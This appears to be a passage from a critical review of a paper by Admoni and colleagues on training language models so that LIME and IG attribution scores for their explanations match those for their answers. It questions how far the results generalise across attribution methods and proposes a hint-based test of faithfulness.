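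Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested CC-SHAP and six other measures on models with known reasons for their answers. For example, they gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, and a good measure should prefer the explanation that matches the fact each copy was given. All seven measures often failed to beat random choice. The experiment didn't cover the LIME and IG versions, but it is a good reason not to assume they work.

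A user of these scores has to argue that a result holds under other choices of dataset and attribution method. The gains from training carried over to other datasets but not between attribution methods. After training on the commonsense questions, the larger model's average LIME correlation on a different dataset rose from 0.195 to 0.216. When the researchers trained that model with IG scores, its LIME correlation on the commonsense questions stayed at 0.177.

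The best explanation under LIME was also the best under IG only about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would give the same figures, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. Which explanation counts as the most self-consistent therefore seems to depend almost entirely on the method.

They deny that training merely exploited quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also improved even though they trained only on rank correlation. This is weak evidence, since both measures use the same attribution scores and would share any error in them. A check on a Qwen model adds little support, since the average correlation for the worst explanations rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087 and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

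Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that they tested small and medium-sized models on multiple-choice questions, and that gains under one attribution method don't extend to others. They also conclude that their work is progress toward models whose explanations rest on the evidence behind their decisions. The experiments support the narrower claim that training on one method's scores can modestly raise the correlation between that method's scores for answers and its scores for explanations.

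The researchers could test the broader claim by adding a hint to each prompt and keeping the questions where removing the hint changes the answer. If the correlation is a good measure, explanations that cite the hint as a reason should score higher than explanations that give another reason.
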